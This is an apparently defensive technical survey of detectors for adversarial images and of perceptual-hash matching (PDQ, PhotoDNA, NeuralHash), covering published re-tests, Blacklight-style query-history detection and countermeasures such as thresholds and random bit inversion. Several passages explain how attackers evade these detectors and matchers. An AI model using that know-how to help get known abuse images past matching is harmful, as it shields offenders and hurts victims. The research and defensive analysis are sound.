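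One of the four detectors added random noise to an image and checked whether the network's scores for each label changed, much as the blur test compares an image with its blurred copy. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. It caught their adversarial images because the network labelled them with unusual confidence or noise easily changed their labels. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested it with adversarial images that had neither property, and the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the detector's false-positive rate on ordinary images.

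A second detector applied two tests that seemed to conflict. An image passed if random noise left its label unchanged and a deliberate attack could change the label quickly. The designers assumed that adversarial images could not pass both tests. Tramèr and colleagues found images that did, which reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of them. They suspected that the designers' own attack had failed because it optimised for four goals at once and one goal dominated the others. The three-test detector also relies partly on conflicts between its tests.

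The third defence combined several networks with a detection step and was so complicated that standard attacks failed. However, a simpler attack aimed at one important component succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

The fourth defence came closest to holding up. Its designers had trained a separate detector for each label on adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers had done everything right and expected the defence to hold. But at a 5% false-positive rate, their new attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. The original attack had wasted some of its permitted change to the image on fooling detectors that did not affect the decision.

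None of these re-tests needed new techniques. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that worked on an earlier one, without adapting it properly. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the new results, and the others did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen does not show how often detectors fail in general. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) then reduced the accuracy of four more detectors to 0%, again with no detections, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

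### Detection in 2026

Designers now often test a detector by attacking it and the classifier together. *USAD* (2026), a paper on a statistical detector, gives the attacker full access to both, and *GraphRectify* (2026), on transferring a detector from one network to another, uses joint attacks in its final evaluation. But *Position* (2025), which is mainly about attacks on language models, describes progress as slow even against small changes to an input, and attributes this partly to evaluations that lack rigour.

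In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four standard types of detector directly, with each threshold set for about 5% false positives. Between 97% and 100% of successful adversarial images went undetected. The detectors used the classifier's confidence, its full set of label scores, or patterns inside the network, and an informed attacker could make all of these look normal.

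Their own detector uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, they generate adversarial images that fool the classifier and are difficult for the current verifier, then train the verifier to label them correctly. The detector rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's label. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, between 51% and 57% of successful adversarial images still passed. In a CIFAR-10 experiment without the adversarial training, 99.8% passed, so nearly all the improvement came from training against attacks on the verifier.

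The results were much worse when the attackers had an L2 limit of 3.0 instead. About 95% of images passed on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house numbers, but only 38% passed on STL-10, which has larger pictures. Picture size may explain the difference. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7 on a 32 by 32 picture and 5.2 on a 96 by 96 one. If the researchers kept the original sizes, an L2 limit of 3.0 is looser than the pixel limit on the small pictures and stricter on the large ones.

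At a 1% false-positive rate, the verifier caught only 22% to 29% of images from the pixel-limited attack it was trained on. A platform that screens every upload would need a false-positive rate about a thousand times lower.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier that withstands changes half as large. This gives researchers a way to judge a detector's results before anyone has broken it.

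Let *f* be a classifier combined with a detector. For each image, *f* returns either a label or a rejection. Let *x* be an ordinary image with correct label *y*, and let *d* measure the distance between two images. Then *f* is robust at *x* up to distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and returns either *y* or a rejection for every image *z* with *d(x, z) ≤ ε*.

The new classifier, *g*, first runs *f* on the incoming image *z*. If *f* returns a label, *g* returns the same one. If *f* rejects *z*, *g* searches all images within *ε/2* of *z* for any that *f* accepts, and returns that image's label. Suppose an attacker has changed *x* into *z*, with *d(x, z) ≤ ε/2*. The classifier *g* still gives the correct label, for these reasons:

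1. If *f* accepts *z*, its label must be *y*, because *z* is within *ε* of *x*.
2. If *f* rejects *z*, the search always finds an acceptable image. The original *x* is within *ε/2* of *z*, and *f* accepts it.
3. The search may find a different image, *w*. The distance from *x* to *w* is at most the distance from *x* to *z* plus the distance from *z* to *w*, so *d(x, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε*. Since *f* accepts *w*, its label must also be *y*.

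Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If the only valid codes are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid code into the other. It can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer valid code.

The search usually makes *g* too slow to run. With *ε* = 8/255, it covers changes of up to four steps in either direction, so each colour value has up to nine options. A 64 by 64 colour picture has 12,288 values, which gives up to 9<sup>12,288</sup> candidates. Cleverer searches are possible, but for a neural network no efficient method is sure to find an acceptable image.

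The slow classifier is still useful for checking claims. Suppose a detector's designers report 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes up to 8/255. If so, Tramèr's proof implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy for changes up to 4/255. The best classifier at the time achieved about 79%, so either the designers had made a major advance in classification or their detector was weaker than they thought.

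Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robust accuracy, he calculated a lower bound by subtracting the classifier's ordinary error rate and the detector's false-positive and miss rates from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, so the lower bound was 56% for changes up to an L2 norm of 4. The best classifier achieved 10% for changes half that size. The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors, including *Feature Squeezing*, which smooths images or reduces their colours, implied a classifier more robust than any then known.

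The check can show that a claim is implausible, but not that it is false, because a classifier too slow to use could still be more robust than a practical one. Tramèr considers this unlikely, since a shortage of training data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robustness, and his construction needs no extra data. He allows that he could be wrong. Passing the check is also only weak evidence for a claim. One of the two detectors that passed was the noise-based one that fell from 71.4% to 0% in the 2020 re-test.

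The proof also works in reverse. A classifier robust up to *ε/2* can be turned into a slow detector robust up to *ε*, which rejects an image if the classifier gives any other image within *ε/2* a different label. Being allowed to reject images therefore roughly doubles the size of change a system can withstand, and certified results, which have mathematical guarantees, fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255.

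### When the answer is match or no match

Tramèr's result is about classifiers, so applying it to image matching is an inference. The proof carries over because it works with any set of labels, including just "match" and "no match". Suppose a matcher with a detector is correct on unaltered images and flags every change of up to *ε* that would cause an evasion or collision. The same search then gives a slow matcher that withstands changes of up to *ε/2* without flagging anything.

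The plausibility check is weaker for matching, where high robustness to small pixel changes would not be a surprising breakthrough. A matcher only has to recognise pictures on a list, whereas a classifier has to label pictures it has never seen. If a platform kept the pictures themselves, it could match any upload within a small pixel distance of one of them. An attacker could not evade this with a change smaller than that distance, or cause a collision with a picture that was not already very similar.

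A platform that has only hashes cannot compare pixels in this way, and comparing pixels would miss cropped copies. It would do better to compare a detector's claim at *ε* with the most robust perceptual hash at *ε/2*, where both tolerate the same ordinary edits. This check applies only to distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, as step 3 requires. Pixel norms do, but similarity scores such as SSIM may not, and large crops and rotations exceed small pixel limits.

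The re-test results probably apply better to evasion than to collisions, because an attacker trying to evade a match has a much wider choice of hash codes and so more freedom to satisfy a detector as well.

### How to check a detector's results

A useful evaluation includes an attacker who knows the whole detector, including its thresholds. Testing new attacks is not enough, because someone using a new attack may still know nothing about the detector. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), on a detector for models that handle images and text, includes tests on new datasets and attack methods, which measure how well the detector generalises. If a detector examines query history, the attacker must also be free to change the pattern of queries. Outsiders should be able to repeat the tests. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for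 seven of the ten detectors they tested and had to rebuild those seven.

The detection rate means little unless the false-positive rate is fixed in advance. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting detection at a 1% false-positive rate. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be misleading because it depends on the share of test images that are adversarial. If half are adversarial, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate has a precision of 98%. On the large platform in the earlier example, where adversarial images are far rarer, only about one in 2,200 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

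The attack must also target the detector and the matcher together, and count as a success only if the same image gets past both. Testing them separately can make the defence look too strong, because the detector may recognise images made to fool the matcher alone. It can also make the defence look too weak, if the changes that get an image past the detector restore the correct match result. Tests of evasion should start with images that match, and tests of collisions with images that do not.

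Finally, the ordinary images should include ones edited in the ways people commonly edit them, such as crops, screenshots, filters and repeated compression, and any flag on them should count as a false positive. Edited copies of known images belong in this group too, because a person can recompress a picture without trying to evade anything. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much a change to an image grew as it passed through a network's layers. On average, the growth exceeded the normal range for 87.5% of attacks and 3.6% of harmless edits. A detector that flagged 3.6% of harmless edits would raise far too many false alarms to screen every upload.

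## Detecting the series of queries behind an attack

The detectors described so far examine one image at a time. A black-box attacker usually has to submit many images, many of them nearly identical, because the attacker can learn whether a change helped only from the system's answers. A defender who records past queries can look for such a series, an approach called stateful detection.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting the series of queries behind an attack on an image classifier. Its detector compares each new query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account, and bans the account if the new query is too close to them on average. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) later found that the detector needed about 52 queries to notice an attack. An attacker who opened a new account after each ban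 could still finish. In one example, the attack took 328 queries, of which the detector stopped six.

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built in response, keeps a single record of queries from all accounts, so an attacker cannot hide the series by switching accounts. It detects attacks by the similarity of their queries. In eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together, by L2 distance, than two ordinary images.

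### How Blacklight recognises near-copies

Blacklight processes each incoming image in five steps:

1. It coarsens the colour values. To each value *x* it adds a secret random number *s*, called a salt, and computes *⌊((x + s) mod 255) / q⌋*, where *q* is normally 50 and the brackets mean rounding down. This leaves only six possible values.
2. It lays the coarse values out in one long row and cuts the row into overlapping windows. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 windows of 20 values each. For the larger ImageNet pictures the windows are 50 values long.
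3. It applies a cryptographic hash function, SHA-3, to each window together with a second secret salt.
4. It keeps the 50 largest hash values as the picture's fingerprint.
5. It flags the query if more than 25 of the 50 also occur in the fingerprint of a single earlier query. The service then refuses to answer.

A cryptographic hash of a whole picture finds only exact copies. Blacklight can also match near-copies because it makes most of their pieces identical before hashing them. Coarsening removes most small changes, and cutting the row into windows confines the rest to a few windows.

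An invented example with ten colour values, no salt and windows of four shows the effect. The first query has the values 12, 67, 118, 171, 203, 88, 31, 140, 95 and 222. For the second query, the attacker changes every value slightly, to 15, 63, 121, 168, 207, 91, 28, 137, 101 and 219. Dividing each value by 50 and rounding down gives the rows 0123410214 and 0123410224, which differ only in the ninth place, where 95 became 101.

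| Window | First query | Hash | Second query | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0123 | 4821 | 0123 | 4821 |
| 2 | 1234 | 9075 | 1234 | 9075 |
| 3 | 2341 | 1366 | 2341 | 1366 |
| 4 | 3410 | 7718 | 3410 | 7718 |
| 5 | 4102 | 2950 | 4102 | 2950 |
| 6 | 1021 | 8243 | 1022 | 0594 |
| 7 | 0214 | 3307 | 0224 | 6120 |

If the detector keeps the three largest hashes, the first fingerprint is 9075, 8243 and 7718, and the second is 9075, 7718 and 6120. They share two of three hashes, more than half, so the detector flags the second query. Without the coarsening, every window would differ and the fingerprints would share no hashes.

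Keeping the largest hashes amounts to taking a random sample of windows, because the output of SHA-3 looks random. Identical windows always get the same hash, so two near-copies mostly keep the same windows. An attacker who does not know the salts cannot tell which windows are kept. Blacklight also indexes each fingerprint by its hash values, so it can find a match without comparing a new query with every old one.

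### Detection rates and cost in 2022

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image-classification tasks against eight attacks, and it detected all eight. For seven of them, it flagged over 96% of the queries and detected the attack after 2 to 8 queries on average. The eighth, which starts from an unrelated picture and approaches its goal slowly, took 18 to 42 queries to detect. When the service refused all flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, most of the eight succeeded over 90% of the time on ImageNet.

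Blacklight's false-positive rate was 0.37% on a million ImageNet pictures. It also averaged 0.37% across Flickr searches that each collected 80,000 pictures under one keyword, and was 1.74% on stills from YouTube videos. However, the researchers had removed pixel-identical duplicates from the Flickr and video sets. The 587,137 stills included 33,227 duplicates, and Blacklight would have flagged all of them because identical pictures have identical fingerprints. Counting them would raise the rate on the stills to about 7%.

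A fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, and a million need about 2 gigabytes. Checking a small picture against a million earlier ones took 4 to 8 milliseconds on a desktop computer, while Chen and colleagues' detector took 12 seconds when the researchers pooled all accounts. A platform with 100 million uploads a day would add about 200 gigabytes of fingerprints each day, so Li and colleagues expected operators to clear the record every day or two. They calculated that an attacker who stopped at each refusal and waited for the next daily clearance would need about three years.

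They also designed attacks against Blacklight itself. These succeeded in up to 25% of attempts with the pixel salt switched off and in none with it switched on. Attackers who knew all the settings except the salts avoided detection, but only by changing each query so much that the answers no longer helped them.

### The re-evaluation in 2023

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested Blacklight and three other stateful detectors against six known attacks, which they modified to adapt to the detector's refusals. For every combination of detector and dataset, one or more attacks succeeded in at least 99% of attempts. Most attacks needed fewer than 10,000 queries, and at the prices of commercial image-recognition services, the detector added at most about $18 to the cost of an attack.

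The researchers then tried to repair Blacklight, with little success:

| Version of Blacklight | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Default settings, CIFAR-10 | 81% to 99% |
| Looser similarity threshold, CIFAR-10 | above 63% for every attack |
| PHash, an older perceptual hash, as fingerprint | 99% (one attack) |
| PDQ as fingerprint | 96% (one attack) |
| Combined with PIHA, a similar detector, CIFAR-10 | 63% to 95% |

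The looser threshold also raised the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of such detectors and analyse the trade-off between detection and false positives.

Feng and colleagues exploited the fact that each refusal reveals something about which queries are similar enough to trigger the detector. They considered having the service answer randomly instead of refusing, but an attacker could recognise random answers from their distribution, and one may happen to be the wrong label the attacker wanted. A platform that matches images could instead answer as usual and pass the flag to its staff. The attacker would then learn nothing from the detector, though the attack could continue until staff acted.

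### Detectors since 2023

Newer detectors use more than the similarity between two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. The queries in an attack then form a tree, because the attacker tries many variations of one image, moves to a better one and starts again. Ordinary queries don't form this pattern. In their tests, the attack of Feng and colleagues succeeded in 4.08% of attempts against this method, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The method's false-positive rate was 0.04%.

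Within two years, Ali, Azad and colleagues re-tested this detector and two others in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), and report that all three are vulnerable. The strongest, AdvQDet, compares queries using an image-recognition network. A new attack beat it in 39% of cases when each colour value could change by about 13 steps out of 255, and in 75.5% when the limit was about 23 steps and the attacker could restart up to 22 times. Periodically clearing the record makes such restarts easier, so the three-year estimate for Blacklight may not hold for other attacks. Randomly cropping each image before the network processes it reduced attack success by up to 26.5%. Random changes to hash bits, which the next section covers, can hinder repeated queries in a similar way.

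Blacklight has also performed poorly against attacks developed after it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack that Blacklight never detected at its standard ImageNet settings.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that collects similar queries, then also checks whether the classifier's confidence scores depend on earlier ones. The scores should show this dependence in an attack, where each query builds on earlier answers, but not in a series of similar stills from a security camera. The detector found up to 100% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, and withstood the attack of Feng and colleagues. Nobody appears to have re-tested it independently yet.

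Instead of confidence scores, a matcher computes the distance from each upload to the closest entry on the reference list. In a gradual evasion attack, this distance should rise over the series of queries until it passes the match threshold, and in a deliberate collision it should fall. A defender could look for such a trend, though this would need testing on real uploads.

### When a matcher could use query history

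All these experiments used detectors to protect classifiers, and there appears to be no published test of query-history detection in front of a perceptual-hash matcher. The closest comparison is with attacks that use only the classifier's final label, since a platform's user sees at most whether an upload was blocked. Feng and colleagues tested such attacks against Blacklight on ImageNet. One attack, which succeeded if it caused any wrong label, resembles evasion and worked in 93% of attempts after about 1,000 queries. Two others had to produce a particular label, which resembles a deliberate collision, and each succeeded in 50% of attempts, after roughly 28,000 and 38,000 queries. A limit on uploads per person might obstruct these targeted attacks even without a detector.

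Someone who tests versions of a known abuse image on a live service also takes a large risk, because every version that still matches can lead to a report to the authorities. Query-history detection would be more useful where a match has milder consequences, as with copyrighted pictures.

The detector works only if the attacker sends the series of queries. Attackers can run PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash on their own computers, prepare an image there and upload only the finished version, so query history offers these three hashes little protection against a capable attacker. Checking images on users' phones has the same problem. Keeping the query record on the phone would not help, because the attacker controls the phone and could read the salts.

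A secret hash function does not fully solve this, because an attacker can still prepare the image on a substitute model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight cannot detect such an attack. When they combined Blacklight with a classifier trained on adversarial images, the substitute-model attack they tried on CIFAR-10 failed every time. A matcher would need a hardened hash to resist these attacks.

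An attacker can defeat a detector that keeps a separate record for each account by spreading queries over many accounts. Feng and colleagues defeated the detector of Chen and colleagues with 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack. Blacklight avoids this problem on a single service by keeping one record for all accounts, but an attacker could divide the series among several platforms that use the same hash. To recognise the series, the platforms would have to share their fingerprints and salts, and a leak at any of them would expose every platform's salts.

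### People who send the same picture many times

Many users have innocent reasons to repeat an upload, such as posting a picture to several groups, retrying after a lost connection, or passing on a meme that millions have already sent. Blacklight's rule of refusing the second near-copy would therefore be unacceptable on a social network. Even without exact duplicates, a false-positive rate of 0.37% on 100 million uploads a day would wrongly flag 370,000 of them.

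The platform can ignore exact repeats when looking for a series. If the matcher always gives the same answer to the same picture, an attacker learns nothing by sending it twice. A cryptographic hash of the decoded pixels would identify these repeats with little computation.

Recompressed copies may cause fewer problems than expected. Suppose recompression moves every colour value by 3 out of 255, and the values are spread evenly within the coarse steps of 50. Each value then has a 6% chance of crossing into another coarse step, so a window of 20 values stays the same with a probability of 0.94<sup>20</sup>, or about 29%. The two fingerprints would share about 15 of 50 hashes, below the threshold of 25. A perceptual hash would match the copy, which is why Li and colleagues decided against using one. When they tried a simple one called dHash, it flagged over 10% of the Flickr pictures and 67%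 of the video stills.

Bursts of photographs and video stills would still cause false alarms. A platform could wait for dozens of similar but not identical uploads before acting, since the attacks usually need hundreds or thousands. This would spare most users, but it would also let the attacker get answers to dozens of queries before the platform acted.

### The privacy cost of remembering uploads

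A query-history detector has to keep a fingerprint of every upload, while an ordinary matcher can delete an upload's hash as soon as it finds no match. Nearly all of the stored fingerprints come from people who have done nothing wrong.

The fingerprint does not contain enough information to rebuild a typical photograph. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, its 50 windows cover at most 2,500 of the 150,528 colour values, and only in coarse form. But anyone who holds the record and the salts can compute a picture's fingerprint and check whether somebody recently uploaded it. If the record also includes account names, they can see who did. An employee, a hacker or a government could use this to trace a leaked document or a political cartoon, even though neither is on the reference list.

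Clearing the record daily limits how many uploads a theft could expose. Deleting the old salts as well gives more protection, because without them nobody can test pictures against a stolen copy. But daily clearing also erases attackers' earlier queries, and keeping the record longer to catch them would put more people's uploads at risk.

To detect evasion, the platform could keep fingerprints only of uploads that matched the reference list. An attacker who changes a known picture in small steps will eventually send a version that no longer matches but closely resembles one that did, and the detector could compare the two. This method would not detect deliberate collisions, which begin with harmless pictures that match nothing. An attacker could also avoid it by making larger changes between uploads.

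## Simple changes to an existing matcher

An operator who replaces a perceptual hash has to recompute the reference list from the original pictures, which a platform that received only hashes doesn't have. It is much easier to keep the hash function and change something around it, such as the match threshold or the number of stored hashes. Two studies of such changes disagree about how vulnerable existing hashes are. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) report in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* that an attacker could alter more than 99.9% of images to avoid a match, and they consider six simple countermeasures weak. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) found in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are fairly robust against attackers with limited queries and limited distortion. They propose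 inverting some of the hash bits at random to make the hashes more robust.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used black-box attackers who could see the hash of every trial image. For PDQ, the experiments compare as follows:

| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 in each of ten runs | 100 |
| Queries per image | up to 8 million | up to 5,000 |
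| Bits that must change, out of 256 | more than 70, 85 or 90 | at least 77 |
| Distortion limit | none fixed in advance | 0.1 |
| Success rate | 100% | at most 1% |

The distortion is the L2 norm adjusted for picture size, so a limit of 0.1 allows a typical change of about 25 steps out of 255 per colour value. This limit explains only part of the gap. With a threshold of 90 bits, Jain and colleagues still succeeded within a distortion of 0.1 on 73.4% of images. The required number of bits cannot explain the rest, because 90 is more than 77. The remaining explanations are the query budget and differences between the attacks. Jain and colleagues used 800 trial images per round and needed a few hundred rounds for most pictures. Even 200 rounds would take 160,000 queries, 32 times the budget in the other study.

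Madden and colleagues call their limits realistic, but they also say that the hash programs ran slowly on their computers, which restricted how many images and queries they could try. An attacker with a copy of the hash function can make as many queries as computing time allows. Neither experiment reproduces the situation of an attacker testing uploads on a live service, who would struggle to make 5,000 queries and would see only whether the service blocked each picture, not its hash.

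Madden and colleagues count an evasion as successful only if at least 30% of the hash bits change. They chose this figure because McKeown and Buchanan had found that the hashes of most pairs of different pictures differ by at least that much. This is a reasonable test of whether the altered copy's hash differs from the original's as much as an unrelated picture's would, but a much smaller change is enough to prevent a match. PDQ's recommended threshold is 31 bits, so an attacker needs to change only 32 bits, or 12.5% of the hash.

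The appendix gives success rates for smaller changes too. The table shows the best attack on each hash, with no defence in place.

| Share of bits that must change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |

At PDQ's recommended threshold, the best attack would succeed somewhere between 10% and 64% of the time with only 5,000 queries. NeuralHash would do worse under Apple's plan to require identical hashes, because changing one bit of an image's hash would prevent a match.

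### A higher match threshold

The main drawback of a higher threshold is more false matches. Jain and colleagues estimated the number for WhatsApp, using a reference list of 100,000 pictures and the 4.5 billion images a day that users shared in 2017. PDQ would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day at a threshold of 70, 130 million at 85 and 1.6 billion at 90. The last figure is more than a third of all images shared, and the attack still succeeded on every picture. In an encrypted messaging service, someone might have to decrypt and review these private pictures.

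The estimate of more than a billion wrong flags is for a threshold almost three times the recommended one. Jain and colleagues also tested a lower threshold at first. When they removed duplicate pictures from their data, its false-positive rate fell to nearly zero, so they no longer considered it reasonable for practical use and dropped it. But PDQ's recommended threshold is lower than any they kept, so an operator who follows the recommendation has some room to raise it.

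Their search for duplicates suggests how much room there is. Among about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, they inspected 1,404 PDQ matches at distances from 2 to 54, and 1,339 were real duplicates. At distances from 56 to 66, only 151 of 842 matches were duplicates. If they compared every picture with every other, the 65 false matches up to distance 54 amount to about one per 11 billion comparisons. At that rate, a threshold of 54 would produce roughly 40,000 false matches a day in the WhatsApp example.

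Raising the threshold from 31 to about 50 would stop many attackers with small query budgets, judging by the fall from 64% to 10% in the appendix table, but not an attacker with millions of queries. The number of false matches also grows with the reference list. When Jain and colleagues increased their list from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures, PDQ's false-positive rate at a threshold of 70 rose from about 0.02% to 0.11%. They cite a list of 47.2 million at the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

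Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured the same trade-off for PhotoDNA on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, none of them altered to evade matching. Raising the threshold for the L2 distance between hashes from 150 to 175 increased false matches from 1 to 32 and correct matches from 3,506 to 3,800. The share of similar pictures that PhotoDNA missed fell from 24.1% to 17.8%. Some of the similar pictures were separate shots in nearly the same pose, so the miss rate for true copies is probably lower. Earlier research had suggested that thresholds in this range would produce no false matches and miss fewer than 1% of copies.

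### More stored hashes

A platform could run the attack itself and add the hashes of the altered pictures to its list. This would work if every attack on a picture led to nearly the same hash. To test this, Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures, starting from a different random change each time. Two versions of the same picture were typically about as far apart as the match threshold, so the altered hashes did not cluster. They conclude that adding a few of these hashes to the list would not be enough.

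They did not measure how many new versions an expanded list would catch, however, and it might catch some. At a threshold of 70, two versions that each changed 70 random bits would differ from each other in about 102 bits on average. The measured distances were smaller, which suggests that the attack often changed the same bits. A new version might therefore fall within the threshold of one of the many stored versions. Still, storing 50 versions of each picture would make the list about 50 times longer, and false matches would increase with its length.

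Extra hashes work better against predictable edits than against an attacker's small changes to the pixels, which can produce a vast number of different images. The software described in pkg.go.dev's *PDQ* (2026) computes eight hashes for each picture, which cover its rotations and mirror images. A platform that searches with all eight can recognise a copy that somebody has turned or flipped.

### Extra transformations, secret coefficients and longer hashes

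The platform could also transform each image, for example by smoothing it, before computing its hash. Jain and colleagues argue that this would not stop a black-box attack, because the attacker would query the transformation and the hash function together. The attack needs only the final output, so it would automatically adjust to the extra step.

They make the same argument about secret coefficients. If a platform secretly replaced PDQ's standard block of 256 numbers with a different set, an attacker who knows standard PDQ would not know which patterns matter, but a black-box attacker does not need to know this. The standard block also contains the most important features of the picture, so replacing it would make the hash less reliable at matching ordinary copies.

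Both arguments assume that the attacker can obtain as many hashes as needed, which is realistic when the hash function runs on the user's phone. A secret is more useful on a server that never reveals a hash. Jain and colleagues did not test either change. In a 2020 study of deliberate collisions, Dolhansky and Ferrer concluded that perceptual hash functions should stay secret. How often a picture altered to evade ordinary PDQ would also evade the secret version depends on how much the two sets of coefficients overlap.

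Longer hashes are the most promising of the six countermeasures. PDQ's recommended threshold is 12% of the bits, about twelve standard deviations below the average distance between unrelated pictures. If the bits of a 1,024-bit hash behaved like independent coin tosses, the average distance would be 512 bits and the standard deviation 16, so the equivalent threshold would be 320 bits, or 31%. An attacker would then have to change a much larger share of the hash, and chance matches would stay equally rare. Real bits are not independent, though, and the extra ones may add little new information. Jain and colleagues accept that longer hashes could make attacks harder, but point out that their attacks worked well even at large thresholds.

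Longer hashes may also reveal more about the pictures they were made from. Madden and colleagues trained neural networks to reconstruct pictures from their hashes. For celebrity faces, the reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.57 with PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits, 0.44 with PDQ's 256 and 0.29 with NeuralHash's 96. None was good enough to identify the person, and the networks produced nothing meaningful when the pictures were more varied. A later attack might do better, so a platform that lengthens its hashes would have to treat them as more sensitive.

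### Several matches before a flag

A system can wait until an account has at least *k* matches before flagging it, as Apple planned in 2021. Jain and colleagues tested this idea with a simple model in which an innocent user sends 1,000 ordinary images and an offender sends 1,000 images that include 100 known illegal ones altered to evade matching.

Let *f* be the chance that the matcher flags an ordinary image, and *r* the chance that it flags an altered illegal one. The expected numbers of matches are

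innocent user: *1,000f*,

offender: *100r + 900f*.

If *r* equals *f*, the number of matches follows the same distribution for both users, so no choice of *k* can separate them. In the experiments, *r* and *f* were close enough that the two users were about equally likely to reach any given *k*. With PDQ at a threshold of 70, *f* is about 0.022%, so an innocent user would have 0.22 matches on average. At a threshold of 90, the average would be about 356, and almost any practical *k* would flag everyone.

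The model assumes that the offender alters every illegal image. An offender who forgot to alter ten would produce about ten matches, far more than an innocent user would at a threshold of 70. Requiring a minimum number of matches therefore protects innocent people from occasional errors and still catches careless offenders, but it doesn't stop one who alters every image.

### Inverting random hash bits

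Madden and colleagues propose inverting a random share *q* of the hash bits. Many black-box attacks make tiny changes to an image and use the resulting changes in the hash to work out which direction to change it in. Random inversions make these measurements unreliable. The attacker estimates the direction by dividing the change in the hash by the size of the change to the image, so if the image changes by 0.001, a random variation of about 0.1 in the hash distance becomes an error of about 100. Some of this error is present even without the defence, because hash bits can flip unpredictably when an image changes slightly.

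The table shows how setting *q* = 0.1 affected the success rates of the two strongest attacks. To succeed, an attack had to change 30% of the bits.

| Hash | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 92% to 27% | 69% to 21% |
| NeuralHash | 14% to 0% | 28% to 2% |
| PDQ | 0% in both cases | 1% to 0% |

The PDQ result means little, because only one attack in 100 had succeeded to begin with. The results for a 10% change are more relevant to PDQ, because 10% is 26 bits, which is close to the recommended threshold. There, the best attack's success rate fell from 64% to 0% for PDQ and from 99% to 21% for NeuralHash. PhotoDNA got no protection, and all three attacks succeeded every time.

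Raising *q* above 0.1 made almost no difference. With PhotoDNA and a required change of 30%, the three attacks had success rates of 27%, 21% and 5% respectively, and these rates were the same at *q* = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Madden and colleagues do not explain this. A *q* of 0.1 may already make the hash useless for guiding an attack, in which case the remaining successes came from changes that did not depend on the hash.

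Madden and colleagues also reused the attacks from the undefended tests, without adapting them to the random inversions. If the service chose new bits to invert each time, an attacker who knows about the defence could remove most of the errors by asking for the hash of the same picture several times. With *q* = 0.1, taking each bit's most common value across 11 answers would give the wrong value only about 3 times in 10,000. The service could prevent this by using a secret key to choose which bits to invert, so that the same picture always has the same bits inverted, but Madden and colleagues do not specify whether their defence works this way.

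### How many genuine matches would be lost

Random inversion also affects genuine copies. Suppose a copy's hash has *n* bits and differs from the stored hash in *d* of them. Each differing bit still differs unless the defence inverts it, which leaves *d(1 − q)* on average. Each of the other *n − d* bits becomes different if the defence inverts it, which adds *(n − d)q*. The expected distance is therefore

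*d(1 − q) + (n − d)q*.

For a PDQ copy that starts 10 bits away, with *q* = 0.1, the formula gives 9 + 24.6, or about 34 bits. The copy would usually fail to match at a threshold of 31. The next table applies the formula to the average distances McKeown and Buchanan measured for ordinary edits. The last column assumes the defence inverts each bit independently.

| Copy | Distance before | Average distance after | Chance of a match at 31 |
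|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 26 | 89% |
| Heavily compressed | 2 | 28 | 80% |
| Enlarged by half | 6 | 30 | 59% |
| Small thumbnail | 18 | 40 | 3% |
| Watermarked | 26 | 47 | under 1% |

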